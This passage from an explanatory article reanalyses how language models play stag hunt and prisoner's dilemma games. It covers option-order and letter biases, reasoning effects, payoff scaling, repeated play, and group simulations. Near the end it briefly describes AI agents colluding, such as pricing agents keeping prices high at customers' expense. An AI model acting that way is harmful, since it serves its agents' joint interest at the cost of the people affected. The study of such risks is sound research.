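Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the drop for GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B in both games, especially in the prisoner's dilemma. For GPT-4o in the stag hunt, the drop barely changed, from 33.7 to 33.6 points. The part due to position fell from 48.9 to 29.8 points, but GPT-4o also hunted the stag more often and tied letters to preferences more strongly, which offset that fall.

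GPT-4-Turbo is the exception that Herr and colleagues stress. They report that its drop grew by about 247% with reasoning. That number is the average of two very different increases:

- stag hunt: from 23.3 to 26.9 points, an increase of 15%, and
- prisoner's dilemma: from 4.8 to 27.8 points, an increase of 479%.

Nearly all of the increase comes from the prisoner's dilemma, where the starting figure was only 4.8 points. Averaging the drops in points before calculating the percentage change gives a rise from 14.1 to 27.4, so the drop roughly doubled. The 4.8 baseline is also odd. GPT-4-Turbo's order effect and its link between letters and preferences were 9.7 and 13.5 points in that condition, so the three drops would average 7.7 even if the payoff effect were zero. For the average to be 4.8, at least one of the drops must have been negative, meaning that the model did better on the prompts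 classed as misaligned.

In the stag hunt, GPT-4-Turbo's drop grew only because it chose the stag more often, and its order effect shrank slightly. So whether reasoning made its play worse depends on the disputed answer key.

The claim that GPT-4o did worst also needs qualifying. With answer-only prompts, GPT-3.5 had slightly larger drops in both games. GPT-4o had the largest average drop because reasoning helped it less. At least half of its stag hunt drop comes from hunting the stag, which may often have been right. But the claim holds for the order effect alone when the models reasoned first. GPT-4o's share of A answers then differed between the two orders by 30 percentage points in the stag hunt and 43 in the prisoner's dilemma, while the next largest gaps were 21 and 22.

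The prisoner's dilemma drops do contain some new information. There, silence is correct in only four prompts, so the payoff drop depends on *when* a model stays silent as well as how often. For GPT-4o with reasoning, the three drops must add up to 3 × 31.3 = 93.9 points. Position accounts for 42.6 and behaviour for 5.1, which leaves 46.2 for payoff. Let *s* be its rate of silence in the four prompts where the key calls for silence, and *t* its rate in the other 12. Then

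- *s* − (1 − *t*) = 0.462, from the payoff drop, and
- (*s* + 3*t*) / 4 = 0.597, from its overall rate of silence.

Solving gives *s* ≈ 1.00 and *t* ≈ 0.46, so GPT-4o almost always stayed silent when both players had a common-gain preference and did so less than half the time otherwise. The same calculation for answer-only prompts gives 94% and 65%. GPT-4o was clearly responding to the stated preferences, and more so when it reasoned. A fixed tendency to favor the largest joint payoff would not make its rate of silence depend on those preferences.

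By the study's answer key, these rates mean that reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy in the prisoner's dilemma from about 50% to 65%, while its reported drop shrank by only five points. The higher accuracy is still below the 75% that a player would have scored by confessing every time without reading the preferences.

### Errors that need no answer key

The order effect holds despite all these objections. The 16 prompts combine every version of the content with every version of the format, a design Lin (2025) recommends in *From Prompts to Constructs* because it lets researchers tell a real effect from one caused by presentation.

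The order effect gives a minimum error rate under any sensible answer key. If the correct letter doesn't depend on the order, A is correct equally often in both orders. GPT-4o's share of A answers differed by 48.9 points between the two orders, so under such a key it was wrong in at least half that percentage of its runs, or about 24%. The table gives the minimum for every condition.

| Model | Stag hunt, answer-only | Stag hunt, chain-of-thought | Prisoner's dilemma, answer-only | Prisoner's dilemma, chain-of-thought |
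|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 9% | 33% | 3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 10% | 9% | 5% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 15% | 22% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25% | 10% | 25% | 1% |

The one exception is a prompt where both actions are equally good. This happens in the stag hunt when a player cares about the joint total and is sure that the partner will choose the hare. The prisoner's dilemma has no such tie under either reading of common-gain.

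These figures are minimums, because a model can make many other mistakes. Llama-3-8B's 1% mostly means that, with reasoning, its errors had little to do with order. The link between letters and preferences gives a similar minimum, because A is the cooperative action in half of the prompts for each preference. With reasoning, GPT-3.5's share of A answers in the stag hunt was 55.5 points higher for common-gain prompts than for self-gain ones. The right share was 50% for both, so at least 28% of its answers were wrong. Payoff bias gives no such minimum, because how often a player should cooperate depends on which answers the key counts as right.

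## What later experiments show about newer models and cooperation

GPT-4o's answers depended on the order of the options even when it reasoned first. Experiments from 2026 suggest that newer models mostly avoid this when they reason first and the payoffs favour one action. The options' letters and order still matter a great deal when models answer without reasoning, and order decides most answers when the reasoning ends in a tie. These experiments tested for the same weakness as the 2024 study but did not replicate it, because they used different games and prompts.

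### Changing the letters and the order

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play games with two actions, A and B, and random payoffs. The opponent chose each action with a fixed probability, and the models had to answer with only a letter. The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple statistical tool that uses a model's internal activity to estimate what the model has learned about the opponent. They then calculated which action would give the highest payoff given that estimate.

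The models often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but when it was labelled B the probability was much lower and varied widely. After the researchers swapped the labels, the extra probability stayed with the letter A rather than the first option. GPT-4o had instead favoured a position, and GPT-4-Turbo had favoured the letter B in one of the two games, so a correction that works for one model may not work for another.

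Playing the best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. The models therefore contained useful information that they did not use. Sobotka and colleagues report that this gap mostly disappeared for the newer GPT-5.4 mini in games with two actions, but returned in games with three. Their result concerns how well a model uses such information and does not measure letter preference.

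Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, had three non-reasoning models with 12 to 14 billion parameters play five games with hidden information, including two simple forms of poker, and reversed the order of the options. The results suggested that the models preferred certain labels in most of the games, but had no preference for labels or positions in Liar's Dice.

Their work also shows that the temperature setting can strongly affect the results. At temperature 0, where a model always gives its most probable answer, the action never changed with the state of the game in 16 of 46 combinations of model, game and opponent. At 0.2, this happened in 5 of 50. Herr and colleagues also counted only the most probable letter, which can make a slight preference look like a fixed rule.

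The best evidence on the effect of reasoning comes from *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026), because three of its six models answered the same prompts both with and without reasoning. The models played a version of matching pennies in which the Row player chooses Top or Bottom and the Column player chooses Left or Right. Row gets *k* times a base prize for Top and Left, twice the base prize for Bottom and Right, and the base prize otherwise. Column gets the base prize in the first two cases and twice the base prize otherwise.

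In equilibrium, Row must choose Top half the time whatever *k* is, because any other rate would give Column a reason to favour one side. But a Row player who expects Column to flip a coin would expect to earn an average of (*k* + 1)/2 prizes from Top and 1.5 from Bottom, so the two actions tie when *k* is 2, and Top is better when *k* is 4 or 8.

Foster wrote each game in 12 ways, using three pairs of neutral letters, both assignments of letters to actions and both orders. The table is calculated from the results for a base prize of $100. The first figure in each cell is how often the model chose Top when the prompt listed it first, and the second is how often it chose Top when the prompt listed it second.

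| Model playing Row | *k* = 2 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Immediate answers** | | | |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 85% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 86%, 12% | 66%, 68% | 63%, 72% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56%, 47% | 53%, 55% | 46%, 60% |
| **With reasoning** | | | |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100%, 0% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 100%, 1% | 100%, 100% | 99%, 100% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 100%, 0% | 100%, 91% | 100%, 93% |
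| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98%, 0% | 100%, 95% | 92%, 93% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98%, 2% | 97%, 95% | 98%, 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98%, 0% | 73%, 50% | 100%, 97% |

Gemma 4 shows the effect of reasoning most clearly. At *k* = 4, it chose whichever option was listed first when it answered immediately, but chose Top in either order when it reasoned first. Reasoning also removed most of the models' preference for particular letters as labels. Nemotron, answering without reasoning, chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was labelled Z than when it was labelled W. When the models reasoned, none chose either letter of a pair more than about 53% of the time.

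When *k* was 2, all six reasoning models chose the first option almost every time. Qwen3.8's reasoning described the choice as arbitrary in 98.5% of these cases. Order affected the choice only in a tie, with two exceptions. Gemini 3.8 Flash still favoured the first option at *k* = 4, and Nemotron, when playing Column, chose the first option in 95.5% of its replies across all values of *k*.

The 2024 finding seems to hold for reasoning models in a narrower form. A self-interested player in the prisoner's dilemma always does better by confessing, so most of these models would probably confess whatever order the actions are listed in. The order would be more likely to decide the answer when the two actions tie, as they can for a stag hunter who cares about the players' combined payoff.

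### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

The 2024 study used one set of payoffs per game, so it can't show whether its results depend on those numbers. Multiplying every payoff by a positive number *λ* should make no difference to a player who cares only about points. In the stag hunt, for example, the stag is better when 5*λp* is greater than *λ*(2 + 2*p*). The *λ* cancels, so the threshold for *p* stays at 2/3.

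Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. They used ten values of *λ* from 0.01 to 1,000 and prompts in five languages, and told each player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Each model played 200 games against a copy of itself at each value of *λ*. The last two columns show a model's cooperation rate when told to be cooperative minus its rate when told to be selfish, in percentage points.

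| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest | Effect of "cooperative", *λ* up to 0.1 | Effect of "cooperative", *λ* from 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Every model's cooperation rate changed with the scale, by 8 to 64 points. Han and colleagues checked whether chance could explain this by shuffling the scale labels among whole games, so that rounds of the same game were not treated as independent evidence. The largest departures came at the small scales, where the payoffs were mostly fractions. A cooperation rate for Grok 4.20 would therefore mean little without the payoff scale used to measure it.

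The persona results are stranger. At every scale, Qwen3 and Grok cooperated more when told to be selfish. In these games, Option A always meant defection and Option B always meant cooperation. One possible explanation is therefore that a model may tie the word "cooperative" to the letter A, as GPT-3.5 tied A to common-gain in 2024.

A model may also mistake the penalties in the prompt for rewards. If both players choose A, each gets a penalty of 6, and if both choose B, each gets a penalty of 2. If only one chooses A, that player gets 0 and the other gets 10. If these numbers were rewards, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but B would be the selfish choice and A the cooperative one. The Chinese and Arabic prompts described the outcomes as penalties but included an instruction to maximise a reward.

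Swapping the labels would help distinguish between the two explanations. A model that associates "cooperative" with A would then start to cooperate when told to be cooperative, while a model that misreads the penalties would keep defecting. The labels are a less likely explanation for the effect of scale, because a fixed preference for one letter would not change with *λ*, though a model might rely on the letter more when the numbers are awkward fractions.

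### Repeated play with shuffled labels

Felipe Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* tested 25 models on 38 games and randomized the labels and order of the options. In ten games that pit individual against group interest, average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. With this randomization, a model that chose only by letter or position would have cooperated about half the time in the two-option games, so label and position biases can't produce either extreme.

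Cooperation also rose and fell between generations. Among OpenAI's models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, then rose to 48.4% for GPT-5.4. Among Google's, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's models had the highest average of the three developers, though they ranged from 39% to 72%.

Results from newer models are hard to reconcile with the 2024 claim that apparent cooperation is only attention to large payoffs. The payoffs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma are the same in every round, so a model that chose by the largest combined payoff should make the same choice each time. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after its opponent had cooperated, but in only 4.5% after its opponent had defected. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds and never in the tenth, which was the last.

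That does not make the models cooperative by inclination, because repeated play also gives a selfish player reasons to cooperate. Take an opponent that plays tit-for-tat, which means that it starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. In Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a lone defector gets 5. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat,

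- always defecting earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points,
- always cooperating earns 10 × 3 = 30 points, and
- cooperating nine times and then defecting earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points.

The last round is closest to the one-shot game in the 2024 study, since nobody can punish a defection afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of last rounds. Affonso suggests that such models may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that they may not reason backwards from the end of the game. Taken alone, the last-round figure would also fit a model that is drawn to the largest joint payoff.

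One of the games, the "harsh" prisoner's dilemma, could help decide between these explanations. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate, but a lone defector gets 7 and the other player gets 0. The largest joint total is 7 and requires one player to defect, so a tendency to maximize that total would not particularly favor cooperation. The published tables pool cooperation rates across all ten games, but the data are public, so anyone could compare the last rounds of the harsh game with those of the others.

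The ranking of models also needs care, because they did not all face the same opponents. Nine of the larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. The other 16 also played each other. Opponents had cooperated in 72% of the rounds that Claude Opus 4.6 was responding to, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. If Haiku's opponents had also cooperated 72% of the time, and it had remained as likely to cooperate after each type of move, it would have cooperated in about 51% of rounds after the first instead of 37%.

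That would close nearly half of the gap between the two models. But the models partly caused the difference in how their opponents played, because tit-for-tat cooperates more with a player who cooperates. Uncooperative opponents don't explain GPT-5 Nano's low score, since it cooperated in only 2.1% of the rounds that followed cooperation by its opponent.

### Large groups

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied groups of up to 256 agents. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe in words a strategy that was either collective, putting the group first, or selfish. Each model then turned its strategy into a computer program, which played for 20 rounds. The two kinds of strategy resemble the common-gain and self-gain preferences in the 2024 study. Because a program plays each round, the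 model does not reread a list of options at every move.

In their public goods game, players get back less of what they contribute as the group grows. Each player keeps one unit or contributes it, and the game doubles all contributions and shares them equally. A contributor gets back half a unit from their own contribution in a group of four, but 1/32 of a unit in a group of 64. The other two games were a collective-risk game, in which half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster, and a common-pool game, in which players harvest a stock that can run out.

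Group welfare generally fell as the share of selfish strategies grew, although it stayed fairly high for Gemini in the public goods game. GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies came close to the worst possible result in that game. Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of anyone earning more. The table shows where these populations settled, with welfare running from 0% for the lowest possible total to 100% for the highest.

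| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In large groups, selfish instructions spread because each user did better with them, and everyone ended up worse off. The simulation assumes that users can see each other's success and switch freely, so it shows a pressure towards selfish instructions but does not predict what real users would do. It also compares three models from the same period, so it does not show whether newer models do better or worse than older ones.

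### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Researchers in cooperative AI worry about such outcomes because companies and individuals increasingly let AI agents act for them, and those agents will interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation by Lewis Hammond and more than 40 co-authors, distinguishes three kinds of failure. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to act together. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate although they could all gain from it. Collusion is cooperation that harms others, as when pricing agents keep prices high at customers' expense.

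A high cooperation rate is not always good, because cooperation can be collusion. In the original story of the prisoner's dilemma, the suspects cooperate with each other against the police.

The 2024 study is most relevant to miscoordination. Suppose two copies of GPT-4o play a stag hunt, with the stag as option B in one prompt and option A in the other. Judging by the model's immediate answers in the comparison with people, the first copy would always hunt the stag, but the second would join it in only about a quarter of games. The copies would have the same goal and payoffs, but would fail to coordinate because their prompts labeled the options differently.

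A biased agent is also easier to exploit. An opponent who knows that a reasoning model takes the first option in a tie can predict its move in matching pennies. Foster gave the models a random-number tool that could make their moves unpredictable, but several often didn't use it. With the tool available, an opponent who had learned their habits could still earn about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium against Qwen3.8, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 and Nemotron. Foster found no clear gain against Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna, which used the tool in most rounds. Many users may rely on the same model, so an opponent could learn its habits by playing one agent and then exploit other agents that run on it.

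The study's most general lesson is that a cooperation score may not be valid, because it can depend on the letters used as labels, the order or the scale of the payoffs. A developer who uses such a score to decide whether an agent is fit to negotiate could therefore be misled. Randomising the labels, as Affonso did, keeps a preference for one letter from being mistaken for cooperation, but Han and colleagues found that the score can still change with the scale of the payoffs.

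A one-shot prompt is much less useful for studying conflict and collusion between real agents, which depend on reputation, communication and learning. The imagined fellow player in the 2024 study could not remember a betrayal, make a promise or change its strategy. A single-round game also cannot show when an agent would cooperate in a long relationship. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, cooperated in 87% of first rounds and in no last rounds. Such a game also leaves out the pressure that Willis and colleagues simulated, where users replace agents that earn less.

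Deployed agents may also work from long instructions, use tools and deal with the same partners for months, and they rarely choose between two letters with exact payoffs. Their choices may still depend on irrelevant details of how a task is presented, but experimenters would have to vary those details in realistic tasks to find out how much.
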